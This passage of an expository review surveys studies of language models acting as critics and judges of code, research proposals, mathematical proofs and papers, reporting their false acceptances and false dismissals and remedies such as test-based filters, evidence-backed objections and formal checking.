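*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri et al., 2026) describes the largest of these panels, which combined seven models with three prompts each. The 21 configurations checked whether product descriptions supported statements about colour, weight and other attributes. The mean correlation between their errors was 0.36, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The correlation was 0.53 between prompts within a model family and 0.34 between families.

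All these correlations come from general judging tasks and could be higher or lower for research critique. ReviewerToo's results suggest that its personas also share many errors. If the votes of its critical and permissive personas cancelled out, and the other 11 personas were independent and each matched the conference's decision 70% of the time, their majority would match it 92% of the time. The actual figure was 75%. Some of the shortfall may come from odd decisions by the conference, which would make every sensible reviewer look wrong at once.

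### A new persona or a different model?

Scarinci and colleagues' results favour varying the model over varying the prompt. By the formula, three prompts on one model are equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges, and one prompt on three models is equivalent to about 1.8. Accuracy was also higher with three models (91.8%) than with three prompts (89.9%).

The other two studies show that using a different model doesn't always help much. In Kohli's panel, models from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different families. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60. Hossain and colleagues found opposite results on two datasets. On one, errors were less similar between two prompts for the same model (0.14) than between two different models (0.21). On the other, errors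 were more similar between prompts for the same model, by 0.19.

None of these studies varied personas. Hossain and colleagues, for example, compared prompts that asked for either a direct choice or separate ratings. Kohli notes that persona prompts could change how errors correlate, but a low correlation would not be enough to show that the personas help. For example, ReviewerToo's critical and permissive personas rarely agree, but neither distinguishes good papers from bad ones.

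The best-supported effect of a persona is therefore to change the critic's threshold, which a simpler instruction to a single critic can also do. A persona may also change what the critic looks for. In ReviewerToo, a separate LLM judge ranked the empiricist's reviews above every other persona's for depth, clarity and usefulness, although the empiricist's verdicts were less accurate than the theorist's. An empiricist persona might lead a model to compare the amounts of training text in the reversed-sentence plan. But it can't supply knowledge the model lacks, such as how much scores on planning tests usually vary between training runs. A different model might know this.

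An experimenter could directly test whether personas add anything beyond repetition by giving the same proposals to three panels: five personas on one model, five runs of that model with a neutral prompt, and five different models with the same neutral prompt. The experimenter would use the same voting rule for all three panels and count both kinds of error.

Even a panel with heavily correlated errors can outperform its best member. In the worked example with a correlation of 0.4, the five personas are equivalent to only 1.9 independent judges. But if rejection requires two objections, the panel rejects 9% of sound ideas and 79% of unsound ones, while each persona alone rejects 10% and 60%. Scarinci and colleagues found that none of their 21 configurations outperformed the panel, whose majority matched 95% of the reference labels. That test favours the panel, because 89% of those labels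 became final without expert review once the panel's majority agreed with them.

Kohli found the reverse on two of his three main datasets. On one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone was right 84.2% of the time and the nine-judge panel 77.7%. The five personas in the worked example are equally good, so combining them doesn't reduce accuracy, but when unequal judges get equal votes, the weaker ones can outvote the best. Finding the best judge requires cases with known answers, however. Without them, a panel at least avoids relying entirely on one judge who may turn out to be the worst.

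## Making the critic prove its objections

A panel's vote on an objection doesn't show whether the objection is true. A more direct safeguard is to make the critic back each objection with evidence that another person, model or program can check. Code review is a good place to test this, because anyone can check a complaint about a program by running the code.

### Rejecting programs that work

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) collected more than 700 short Python tasks from three benchmarks. Each task had a written requirement, a correct solution and a buggy one. Five models received the requirement with one of the solutions and had to say, without running the code, whether the solution met the requirement.

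The simplest prompt required only a "yes" or "no", and another required a short explanation after the verdict. The fullest required a verdict and, if it was "no", an explanation and a corrected program. The table shows the results for the simplest and fullest prompts on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 tasks. As before, each pair lists false acceptances first and false dismissals second. d′ and c are calculated from the published rates, with the standard correction for zero counts.

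| Model | Verdict only: errors | d′ | c | Verdict, explanation and fix: errors | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4% / 26.2% | 2.6 | −0.6 | 0.0% / 73.2% | 2.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.4% / 26.2% | 2.6 | −0.6 | 0.6% / 36.0% | 2.7 | −1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5% / 25.6% | 2.0 | −0.4 | 5.5% / 34.1% | 2.0 | −0.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 6.7% / 35.9% | 1.8 | −0.6 | 4.9% / 48.8% | 1.7 | −0.8 |
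| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% / 57.3% | 0.8 | −0.6 | 6.1% / 84.1% | 0.5 | −1.3 |

The fullest prompt made all five models more likely to reject code, but none became clearly better at telling correct code from buggy code. On MBPP, the largest of the three benchmarks, the prompt cut the number of buggy programs GPT-4o accepted from 19 to almost none, but raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 184 to 451.

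Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that the models gave for rejecting correct code. In 48% of them, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without naming an input on which it would fail. In another 14% the model cited a requirement that wasn't in the task, in 13% it claimed an error at a boundary, such as "less than" where the program needed "at most", and in 12% it misread the requirement. The models rarely complained about style or speed. A critic of the reversed-sentence plan would be inventing a requirement if it objected that the researcher doesn't measure the cost of training, because the claim isn't about cost.

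### Testing the critic's own fix

Jin and Chen's remedy uses the corrected program that comes with each rejection. A filter runs the original and the correction on the benchmark's tests, and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the requirement. There are four main outcomes:

- Both programs pass and give the same outputs. The correction was unnecessary, so the filter changes the verdict to "yes".
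- The original passes and the correction fails. The critic broke a working program, so the filter again changes the verdict to "yes".
- The original fails and the correction passes. The critic found a real bug, and the rejection stands.
- Both fail. The filter goes back to the benchmark's own tests and lets the critic judge again, up to twice. If that settles nothing, the original verdict stands.

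The table shows the average error rates of the five models under the fullest prompt.

| Benchmark | False acceptances: before → after | False dismissals: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 3.7% → 4.6% | 54.8% → 16.3% |
| MBPP | 4.4% → 4.5% | 69.0% → 28.9% |
| QuixBugs | 14.5% → 16.5% | 51.0% → 24.0% |

False dismissals fell by more than half on every benchmark, while false acceptances rose by at most two percentage points. The mean rates on HumanEval give a d′ of 1.7 before the filter and 2.7 after it, so the filter improved discrimination and did not just loosen the threshold. Small differences in the table mean little, however. Gemini's false acceptances on HumanEval fell from 7.8% to 6.4%, but a filter that only overturns rejections cannot reduce false acceptances, so the two figures probably come from separate runs.

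The gain comes mostly from the tests, and anyone who already has good tests can run the program against them and skip the critic. Jin and Chen do not report how the filter performs with only GPT-4o's tests, which would be closer to what a reviewer of new code has. Buggy programs went undetected most often on QuixBugs, where many tests are shallow.

### Reasons before verdicts

Some newer models make far fewer false dismissals. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave 12 models 114 pairs of hardware designs written as code, with one correct and one buggy design in each pair. Eleven of the models accepted at most 3.5% of the buggy designs. Their false dismissal rates ranged from 1.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 58.8% for GPT-4.1, with GPT-5.4 at 28.9%. Invented requirements, this time about timing and coding conventions, were again a common cause.

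Mahmud also found that the order of the verdict and the reason affects accuracy. His default prompt asked for the verdict first. In 15 responses, a model gave its verdict, worked through the logic and then reached the opposite conclusion. For three models that normally gave short answers, putting the reason first raised accuracy by eight percentage points on average. Telling them to trace the design step by step after the verdict lowered it by about one point, while having them do so before the verdict raised it by 11 to 16 points, mostly by reducing false dismissals. Jin and Chen's prompts also put the verdict first, which may be one reason asking for explanations didn't help their models.

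### An author agent that answers back

A research paper has no test suite, so Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *DIAGPaper*, replaced it with an opponent. Their system works in three stages:

1. A planning agent reads the paper and chooses criteria that suit it, such as statistical rigour. A separate reviewer agent looks for weaknesses under each criterion and says where in the paper each one occurs.
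2. An author agent checks each weakness against the full paper. It rates the weakness as fully valid, partially valid or invalid, and rates the strength of the evidence. The reviewer can reply, for up to three rounds. The system drops any weakness whose combined score falls below 0.4.
3. A ranking step puts the most serious survivors first. Half of the ranking score depends on the type of weakness, with more weight for types that are more common in metareviews than in individual reviews.

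For one paper on language models of antibodies, 12 reviewer agents proposed 36 weaknesses. One was that the paper had not tried other training objectives. The author agent pointed to the paper's justification and experiments, and argued that leaving out some alternatives doesn't make a design poor. The objection scored 0.32, and the system dropped it along with 21 others. Across all papers, the system kept about 40% of the proposed weaknesses.

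Zou and colleagues call a weakness valid if it is grounded in the paper and supported by specific evidence from it. Their main test used 100 papers for which area chairs had already sorted the human reviewers' comments into valid and invalid. It measured how closely the weaknesses the system raised matched the valid comments in meaning. The full system had an F1 of 50.2, compared with 46.2 for GPT-4o alone. Removing the author agent lowered the score to 45.2, a larger drop than removing either of the other two stages caused.

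The author agent therefore helps the system produce objections like the valid ones, but the evidence that it avoids invalid ones is weaker. The paper reports overlap with the invalid comments only after dividing it by a measure of success on the valid ones. Undoing that division gives DIAGPaper an overlap of about 40.0, barely below GPT-4o's 41.1.

Three senior PhD students also judged 50 weaknesses that matched nothing in the human reviews. They accepted 88.9% of DIAGPaper's as valid and 71.4% of GPT-4o's. But the 50 came from five systems, so each percentage is based on about ten cases, and an older single-agent system also scored 88.9%. Most of DIAGPaper's mistakes (71.4%) were excessive demands, such as large extra experiments outside the paper's scope. An author agent that checks objections against the text can easily miss this kind of mistake, because the experiment is in fact missing,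 even though the paper doesn't need it.

### "Not proven" treated as "wrong"

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar mistake in a simpler setting. Five models audited an assistant's restaurant recommendations. For each recommendation, the model saw the user's criteria, such as a low price and good service, along with several restaurants and excerpts from customer reviews. Half of the recommendations met every criterion. The other half broke one, and at least one of the excerpts shown always revealed the violation.

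The researchers also varied whether the excerpts named the restaurant they described and how much the assistant said about its own checking. Its account ranged from nothing to eight steps, including a claim to have re-examined the criterion that a bad recommendation violated.

The models caught at least 99% of bad recommendations on average at every account length, so longer accounts did not hide the errors. But when the excerpts had no restaurant names, false dismissals rose from 39% with no account to 60% with the longest. Over the same range, d′ went from 2.4 to 2.7 and c from −0.9 to −1.6, so the models became more likely to reject recommendations but no worse at telling good ones from bad. Cai and colleagues found the opposite with images, where supporting explanations made judges more lenient. Chen and colleagues suggest that each claim to have checked something gives an auditor one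 more thing to confirm.

The effect was concentrated in the three open models. The table shows how often they rejected correct recommendations.

| Model | Excerpts without names: no account → longest account | Excerpts with names: no account → longest account |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |

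When the excerpts didn't name the restaurants, about 60% of the model's reasons for rejecting correct recommendations were that it couldn't tell which restaurant an excerpt described. With names, this complaint disappeared, and false dismissals fell from 592 to 342. In about half of those that remained, the model rejected a restaurant because no excerpt confirmed one of the criteria, even though none contradicted it.

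The published percentages imply that these "not proven" rejections rose from about 60 to about 170 when the names were added. Some models seem to have replaced one reason for rejecting with another. Removing a stated reason therefore doesn't always remove the rejection, and the stated reason may not have caused it.

In the worst case, confidence ratings didn't help identify wrong rejections. Qwen3-Next's confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

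For research critique, the easier part of the remedy is to label the evidence the critic receives. If a search for work on reordered text returns ten passages, each should be labeled with the name of its paper and the method it describes. The harder part is to stop the critic from treating missing information as a flaw, as SoundnessBench's strict prompt told models to do.

### When somebody acts on a false objection

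A false objection does more damage if the author believes it. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempt 100 olympiad mathematics problems, of which it got 52 right. Three reviewers each judged the same 100 solutions, accepting or rejecting each one without seeing the right answer. After a rejection, Flash-Lite read the criticism and revised its solution once.

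| Reviewer | Right answers rejected (of 52) | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Wrong answers made right | Right answers made wrong | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite itself | 18 | 41 | 9 | 3 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1 | 27 | 12 | 0 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 52 |

Flash-Lite caught the most wrong answers when it reviewed its own work, but it also rejected 18 of its right answers, about a third of them. It changed three of those 18, and all three became wrong. The other 15 false objections did no harm only because Flash-Lite repeated its original answer. If it had changed all 18 to wrong answers, it would have finished with 43 right answers, fewer than with no review.

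The false objections were specific and stated confidently. In one problem, Flash-Lite objected that 17 sets of three points would not always form 17 different circles, and cited a theorem about circles to argue for a smaller number. It then changed the correct answer, 17, to 7. In another, it supported its objection with an unjustified formula for placing bishops on a chessboard, which gave the wrong total.

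This was a small test with one solver, and the gap between 58 and 64 could be due to chance. The difference in false dismissals, 18 against 1, is much too large to be chance. A researcher who "corrects" a sound plan to satisfy a false objection could do the same kind of damage, and there would be no answer key to reveal it.

### True objections that an author talks away

Programs and numerical answers are unusually easy to check. Many objections to a research plan require new experiments or expert judgment to settle, and in some fields the experiment needed costs as much as the study.

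An author agent can discuss objections that can't be checked by running a test, but it may also persuade the reviewer when it shouldn't. *When AI reviews science* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI referee, given confident rebuttals with no new evidence, raised its score for 81% of papers and lowered it for none. For comparison, *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) reports that after real rebuttals at ICLR in 2024 and 2025, 17% to 23% of scores rose and 75% to 81% stayed the same, although human authors can bring new results. Sahu and colleagues also found that ReviewerToo's performance dropped after rebuttals, and suspect that its reviewers defer too much to authors.

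DIAGPaper's author agent must support its case with evidence from the paper, which should make bluffing harder. But it removes about 60% of the objections, and Zou and colleagues do not report how many of those were true. In the reversed-sentence study, an author agent might reply that reversed text is harder to learn from, so the extra text makes the comparison fair. Nothing in the plan supports this plausible reply, and accepting it would leave the flaw in place.

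### A rule for each objection

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a critique as a claim together with a "witness", meaning enough evidence for somebody else to check the claim. The witness might be a counterexample, a failing test or a contradiction. Jin and Chen recommend something similar for code. They want the critic to cite the clause that the program violates, give an input on which it fails, and separate possible risks from confirmed violations. They did not test this advice. A version for research proposals could read:

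> Review the research proposal below. Write all your objections before you give a verdict. For each one:
>
> 1. Quote the step it attacks. If something is missing, quote the claim or step that needs it.
> 2. Write "wrong" if the text shows the flaw, or "not shown" if the text is silent.
> 3. Explain how the hoped-for result could occur even if the conclusion were false.
> 4. Say what would refute your objection, such as a passage, a calculation or a test result.
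>
> Move any objection that lacks one of these parts to a separate list of suspicions. Base your verdict on the objections marked "wrong". List those marked "not shown" as questions for the author.

Applied to the reversed-sentence plan, the rule sorts four possible objections like this:

| Objection | Step it attacks | Label | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra text could explain a higher score. | "The reversed-text model will get twice as much training text" | Wrong | Doubling the amount of ordinary text does not raise the score. |
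| The models may differ in size. | "train one model on reversed text and another on ordinary text" | Not shown | The author confirms that they are the same size. |
| The plan ignores the cost of training. | None, since the claim is not about cost | Suspicion | – |
| This is unlikely to work. | None | Suspicion | – |

An omission can still count as "wrong" if the text proves it. One SoundnessBench proposal promised less computation but never measured it, which a critic could prove by quoting the promise and the list of metrics together.

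The fourth part of the rule also limits rebuttals. A human or AI author can remove an objection only by supplying the evidence that the critic named in advance, or by showing that the critic named the wrong evidence. For example, the claim that reversed text is harder to learn from would not remove the objection about unequal amounts, because it doesn't address how extra ordinary text affects the score.

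A critic can follow all four steps and still be wrong. Flash-Lite's objection about the circles was wrong even though it attacked a specific step and gave a reason. In Mahmud's study, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a faulty hardware design, but they objected to a piece of code that was legal and never mentioned the actual fault. Somebody other than the critic therefore still has to check each quotation and the reasoning attached to it. Making objections checkable reduces that work to a few specific questions.

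The rule may also lead the critic to accept more unsound research. Experienced reviewers sometimes sense that a benchmark is unreliable before they can say why, and a critic that must prove every objection will leave such doubts out of its verdict. The list of suspicions records these doubts so someone who knows the field can decide which are worth testing.

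## Mathematical proofs, where the verdict can be checked

Experts often disagree about whether a research plan is sound, but they can usually settle whether a mathematical proof is correct. Proofs also resemble research arguments more than programs do, because they are largely prose and leave some steps for the reader to fill in. This makes them a good test of whether an AI critic follows an argument or judges it by how it looks.

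*QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on 272 problems from late undergraduate and early graduate courses. Forty-eight experts marked the resulting proofs, more than 1,300 in all, from 0 to 1, with 0.9 as the pass mark. Seven models then marked the same proofs.

### When the question itself is false

A few of the problems asked for a proof of a false statement. One asked solvers to prove that a network has only one minimum spanning tree (a set of links that connects every point with the lowest total weight) exactly when it has two stated properties. But a network can have only one such tree without having the first property, and some solvers gave a counterexample. DeepSeek-V3 accepted the counterexample as valid but gave the solution only 0.75 because the question had asked for a proof, not a refutation. Gemini 3 Pro gave 0.9 and took marks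 off for a similar reason.

DeepSeek-V3 also praised the claim that the second property alone is equivalent to having a single tree. An expert who marked a GPT-5 Pro solution containing that claim said the claim was false and gave the solution 0.25. So DeepSeek-V3 penalised a correct step and apparently gave credit for a wrong one.

Another false statement came from abstract algebra. Some solvers' proofs of it relied on the false claim that polynomials in two variables, x and y, form a principal ideal domain. In such a system, every ideal (a set closed under addition, and under multiplication by anything in the system) consists of the multiples of one element. The polynomials with no constant term form an ideal that contains both x and y, so its single generator would have to divide both. Only nonzero constants divide both, and the ideal contains none. Nearly every judge gave 0.9 to proofs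 that relied on invented algebra of this kind, but the expert who marked DeepSeek-Prover-V2's version gave it 0.

Both errors come from trusting the expected conclusion over the steps. The counterexample lost marks, although its steps were correct, because it contradicted the conclusion implied by the question. The false algebra passed because it reached the expected conclusion. Belief bias in syllogisms is similar, except that the expectation there comes from general knowledge rather than from the question.

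The judges' instructions may be part of the cause. Gonzalez and colleagues told them to grade only by a rubric, and a rubric that awards marks for proving a statement gives a judge little scope to credit a refutation. Researchers could instead warn the judge in the prompt that the statement may be false, and ask whether the steps prove it, refute it or do neither. A critic of research also needs to be able to conclude that a proposal's question rests on a mistake.

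### Error rates under two rubrics

These cases are only examples, but the error rates show the judges were generally too lenient. Each judge marked every proof under two rubrics. The expert rubric allowed standard theorems, while the course rubric penalised advanced theorems that the solver had not derived. Each pair of percentages in the table lists false acceptances, then false dismissals. The false dismissals for GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick under the expert rubric are calculated from their published pass rates. The d′ and c values are calculated from the error rates.

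| Judge | Expert rubric: errors | d′ | c | Course rubric: errors | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 38.0% / 9% | 1.7 | +0.5 | 34.4% / 11.0% | 1.6 | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.6% / 12.3% | 1.4 | +0.4 | 35.1% / 16.1% | 1.4 | +0.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.8% / 2% | 1.3 | +1.3 | 72.1% / 3.4% | 1.2 | +1.2 |

The course rubric made all three judges slightly stricter but no better at telling good proofs from bad. An improvement was unlikely because the experts had marked only by the expert rubric, so a judge that applied the extra rule would sometimes disagree with them. Some of the false acceptances are also minor, since a proof with one small, isolated error scored 0.75 and failed.

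A general instruction to be stricter would not fix these judges' bias, because the bias varied by subject. DeepSeek-V3 scored proofs in complex analysis 0.14 too low on average, but in the subject it graded most leniently, it scored them 0.20 too high. Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick also gave slightly higher scores to proofs with denser mathematical notation. GPT-5.2 Pro did not, but it gave 0.25 or 0.5 to some submissions that contained only the question and an error message.

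### Marking with and without a model answer

Showing a judge what a correct proof looks like may help it follow the steps. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, tested this with 435 model-written solutions to 145 competition problems. Experts had scored each solution from 0 to 7. Six models scored the same solutions with a reference solution, a marking scheme that assigns points to each step, both or neither. The table shows how far the models' average scores were above or below the experts'.

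| Judge | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
| o4-mini | +1.57 | +0.95 | +0.31 | +0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

Every judge scored too high when given neither document. The marking scheme reduced this bias more than the reference solution did, probably because a judge with only a reference solution still has to decide how much a partial proof is worth.

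Without either document, o3 also separated good proofs from bad ones less clearly, because its scores moved towards the middle of the scale. The averages don't show this. On weak proofs (scored 0 to 2 by the experts), it over-scored by 1.7 points on average, apparently compared with its own scores when it had both documents. On strong proofs (scored 5 to 7), it gave 0.8 points less than it did with both.

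Some of the benefit comes from judges and experts using the same marking scheme. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a different scheme for the same problems, its scores agreed less with the experts'. A critic of a new research idea usually has neither a model answer nor a marking scheme, so the "neither" column is closest to its situation.

### A critic that has not seen the earlier drafts

A critic that reviews several drafts can be swayed by its own earlier comments. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which GPT-5.5 Pro writes a proof and a separate instance of the same model criticises it. The critic keeps its conversation history between drafts so it can check whether the author has dealt with its objections. The system clears that history every three rounds. If a critic that has seen earlier drafts accepts the current one, a fresh critic must also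 accept it before the system treats the proof as finished.

The researchers entered the system in the second round of FirstProof, a challenge with ten research problems and no public solutions. Referees judged six of its proofs correct, with minor revisions at most. Technical errors prevented it from submitting anything for one problem. GPT-5.5 Pro, queried once per problem, solved four of the other nine and cost about $12 per problem, compared with about $350 for the full system.

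On one problem, the continuing critic accepted drafts in seven rounds, and each time a fresh critic rejected the proof. The referees agreed with the fresh critics, finding only partial progress. The continuing critic may have checked mainly whether the author had answered its objections, and so missed gaps it had never raised.

But requiring a second approval makes any system stricter, even if memory makes no difference. Isolating the effect of memory would require comparing fresh second critics with second critics that had read the whole history.

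Fresh critics didn't prevent errors on other problems either. On one, critics rejected every draft, although the referees judged the submitted proof correct apart from minor revisions. On another, a critic passed a wrong proof that depended on a technical claim its cited sources did not support. When the researchers later gave GPT-5.5 Pro this proof again, its review partly identified the weak point but, as in SoundnessBench, understated its importance and recommended only minor revisions. Once given a human solution, the model reported that a substantial part was missing and recommended major revisions.

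A fresh critic is also unlikely to notice that the author has misread the question, because it tends to read the question the same way. Schmitt and colleagues sent the system's attempts at 30 open problems to the mathematicians who posed them. Of the 21 attempts that received a reply, two were correct solutions to an easier problem than the one intended.

### Scoring a solution by what it helps to solve

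A different approach is to use a solution and see what happens, without asking a judge for an opinion. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, call this consequence-based utility. It works in four steps:

1. Collect several candidate solutions to a hard problem.
2. Find one or two related problems with known answers.
3. Show a model the hard problem and one candidate solution, then ask it to solve a related problem. Repeat this many times.
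4. Score the candidate by the share of correct answers. Do the same for the other candidates and compare the scores.

One of their problems is to compute a number that depends on a particular symmetry group. The correct method counts objects called left cells and gives 11,504, while a plausible wrong solution counts different objects and gives 170. A related problem is to compute the same quantity for another group. A model has a good chance of solving it by copying the correct method, but will probably fail if it copies the wrong one.

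The researchers tested the method on 70 problems written by mathematics faculty, each with one expert solution and nine model-written ones, four correct and five incorrect. They tested the same four models both as ordinary judges and as solvers of the related problems, with 64 attempts for each score. The table shows how often the top-scoring solution was correct, and the area under the curve (AUC), which is the percentage chance that a correct solution outscores an incorrect one.

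| Model | Top solution correct: as judge → by consequences | AUC: as judge → by consequences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67.2% → 76.3% | 71.4 → 79.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 72.1% → 74.6% | 69.0 → 79.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 62.6% → 73.4% | 69.5 → 71.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 61.3% → 75.8% | 65.8 → 76.2 |

The gains in AUC show that the method is better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, not just stricter. It gave only 8% to 14% of incorrect solutions a score above the average for their problem, compared with 53% when the two Qwen models acted as judges. But it also gave fewer correct model-written solutions an above-average score, and the share for Qwen3-235B fell from 90% to 52%.

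Scoring by consequences helped experts' solutions most. As an ordinary judge, GPT-OSS-120B scored the expert's solution above the average wrong one on only 49% of problems, compared with 83% when it scored by consequences. Experts often write tersely, and Son and colleagues suggest that ordinary judges prefer longer, more polished answers.

The method works only if the related problems are of suitable difficulty. If they are too easy, the model solves them whatever example it sees, and if they are too hard, it always fails. On a set of easier contest problems, GPT-OSS-20B's top choice was correct 93.5% of the time when it acted as an ordinary judge, compared with 85.6% when it used this method. The score also measures a solution's usefulness, not its correctness, so a solution with the right method and one arithmetic slip could still help a model solve related problems.

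Son and colleagues leave subjects outside mathematics to future work, but one test in the table of conditions for the reversed-sentence plan follows the same idea. The test uses the plan's unequal amounts of text with two models trained on ordinary text, so sentence order can't explain a difference in their scores.

### Approving the premises and letting Lean check the logic

The last design is a formal version of listing what would have to be true, in which software, not the critic, checks the logic. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, with a checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows. Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026), in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, use it for questions outside mathematics. An AI agent turns a question into a mathematical model, states its assumptions and writes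 a Lean proof of its answer. Once Lean accepts the proof, a person reads only the assumptions and conclusions, then approves them or sends them back.

The researchers gave four everyday questions to two agents, one built on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the other on GPT-6.1 Sol. A person typically had to read about 30 lines of a 300-line proof and, in the longest case, 97 lines of a 428-line proof. Both agents produced accepted proofs for all four questions, but the researchers don't report error rates or compare this process with ordinary review.

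In one question, someone has drawn ten black balls from a box of 50 without putting them back, and the agents had to find the chance that the next ball is black. Both agents knew the average share of black balls in similar boxes and how much that share varies, but not the shape of the distribution. They assumed the same standard shape and answered 313/384, or about 82%. A different shape could have changed the answer without making the proof invalid.

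On two other questions, Lean accepted both agents' proofs, but their answers differed. On one, Claude estimated that a cup of coffee would cool from 90 °C to 60 °C in about 22 minutes, while GPT's main estimate was 30 to 32 minutes. The agents had assumed different cups, and only GPT had allowed for the heat stored in the mug. For Claude's answer, Lean had certified only a range of about 18 to 35 minutes, not the 22-minute figure itself.

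The agents also had to estimate how many fish were in an imaginary lake, using simulated surveys they could request. Claude's main answer was between 5,870 and 5,880, and GPT's was about 3,388. Claude's estimate fell to about 2,800 if fish were easier to detect than it had assumed, and rose to about 17,000 if they were harder. Lean can check the calculation for each assumption, but not which assumption fits the lake.

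Lean therefore doesn't check whether the premises are true, or even whether they are consistent with one another, and any conclusion follows from contradictory premises. A person has to catch both problems by reading the premises.

It also leaves open whether the formal statement is the intended one. Gonzalez and colleagues warn that a model may validly prove a weaker or different statement, which an expert would have to notice. Schmitt and colleagues report such a gap in their own work on a problem posed by Paul Erdős. Their written proof gives an explicit upper bound on how fast a quantity grows, but their Lean proof covers only a less precise statement about its growth rate. A reader told only that Lean had checked the result might think it had checked the explicit bound too.

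The reversed-sentence plan could fail in both ways. An agent might wrongly assume that the two models differ only in sentence order, and Lean would then accept a proof that any difference in their scores comes from the order. The agent might also define "plans further ahead" as "gets a higher total score", so that even a proof from true premises would not show which model plans further ahead. Lean would not flag either mistake, but both would be in the few lines that a person has to read.

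## Auditing AI reviewers with planted errors and expert checks

Most research papers come with no right answers to compare a review against, so studies of AI reviewers often compare the AI's scores with human ones. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, did this for 12 models and 898 conference papers. On a ten-point scale, Llama-3.3-70B scored papers from ICLR 2025 an average of 1.8 points higher than the human reviewers did, and GPT-5.4 scored them 0.5 points lower. These averages show that Llama-3.3-70B is more lenient than GPT-5.4, but not which papers either model misjudged. Human verdicts are also an unreliable standard. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, cite two experiments in which the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same submissions. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that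 the other accepted.

An auditor can test an AI reviewer against known answers by planting errors in some copies of a paper and leaving another copy unchanged. Planted errors that the reviewer misses resemble false acceptances, and mistaken objections to the unchanged copy resemble false dismissals.

### Four kinds of error in 30 papers

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) used 15 preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, all posted after the models' training data ended. They kept one clean copy of each paper and had a language model make three altered copies, each with four planted errors, one of each type in the table below. Across the three altered copies, each type appeared once as a subtle error, once as a clear one and once as a blatant one. One paper had too few equations for mathematical errors, so the total was 357 errors instead of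 360.

| Type | A subtle or clear error | A blatant error |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | The text says simulations "predicted" something that the cited paper observed. | An upper limit on the energy of cosmic rays becomes a lower limit. |
| Numbers | A 13-hour calculation made 200 times faster takes 6 minutes instead of 4. | 40% of cases are impossible, and "the remaining 75%" are possible. |
| Mathematics | A minor term changes from plus to minus. | A formula has a square root that doesn't belong there. |
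| General | The text mentions preliminary checks that appear nowhere else. | The abstract says that costs rise steeply, and the body says they rise only mildly. |

Six of the 12 reviewer systems were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each tested with a one-sentence request for a referee report and with full instructions of about 5,900 words. Two more used the same prompts with Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and download papers. Three others were publicly available reviewers. The last was the researchers' own system, Skepthical, which has separate modules to look up cited papers, check equations with algebra software and recalculate numbers.

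Zubeldia and colleagues also tried a 471-word checklist of the four error types, with brief examples. In the table below, the first number in each pair is the share of planted errors found, and the second is the share of objections to clean copies that were judged clearly false in the audit.

| Reviewer | Prompt | Astrophysics: found / false | Machine learning: found / false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One sentence | 36.7% / 1.0% | 43.9% / 5.9% |
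| | Checklist | 52.5% / 19.3% | 65.9% / 10.9% |
| | Full instructions | 53.3% / 5.2% | 72.2% / 11.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | One sentence | 60.5% / 8.7% | 63.9% / 9.2% |
| | Checklist | 68.9% / 17.1% | 76.1% / 21.4% |
| | Full instructions | 61.3% / 3.4% | 81.1% / 13.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One sentence | 11.9% / 7.0% | 11.1% / 3.5% |
| | Checklist | 20.9% / 27.3% | 48.9% / 21.4% |
| | Full instructions | 37.3% / 5.6% | 51.1% / 22.7% |
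| Claude Code | Full instructions | 61.0% / 3.5% | 73.3% / 6.8% |
| Skepthical | Its own | 70.6% / 2.8% | 76.7% / 4.0% |

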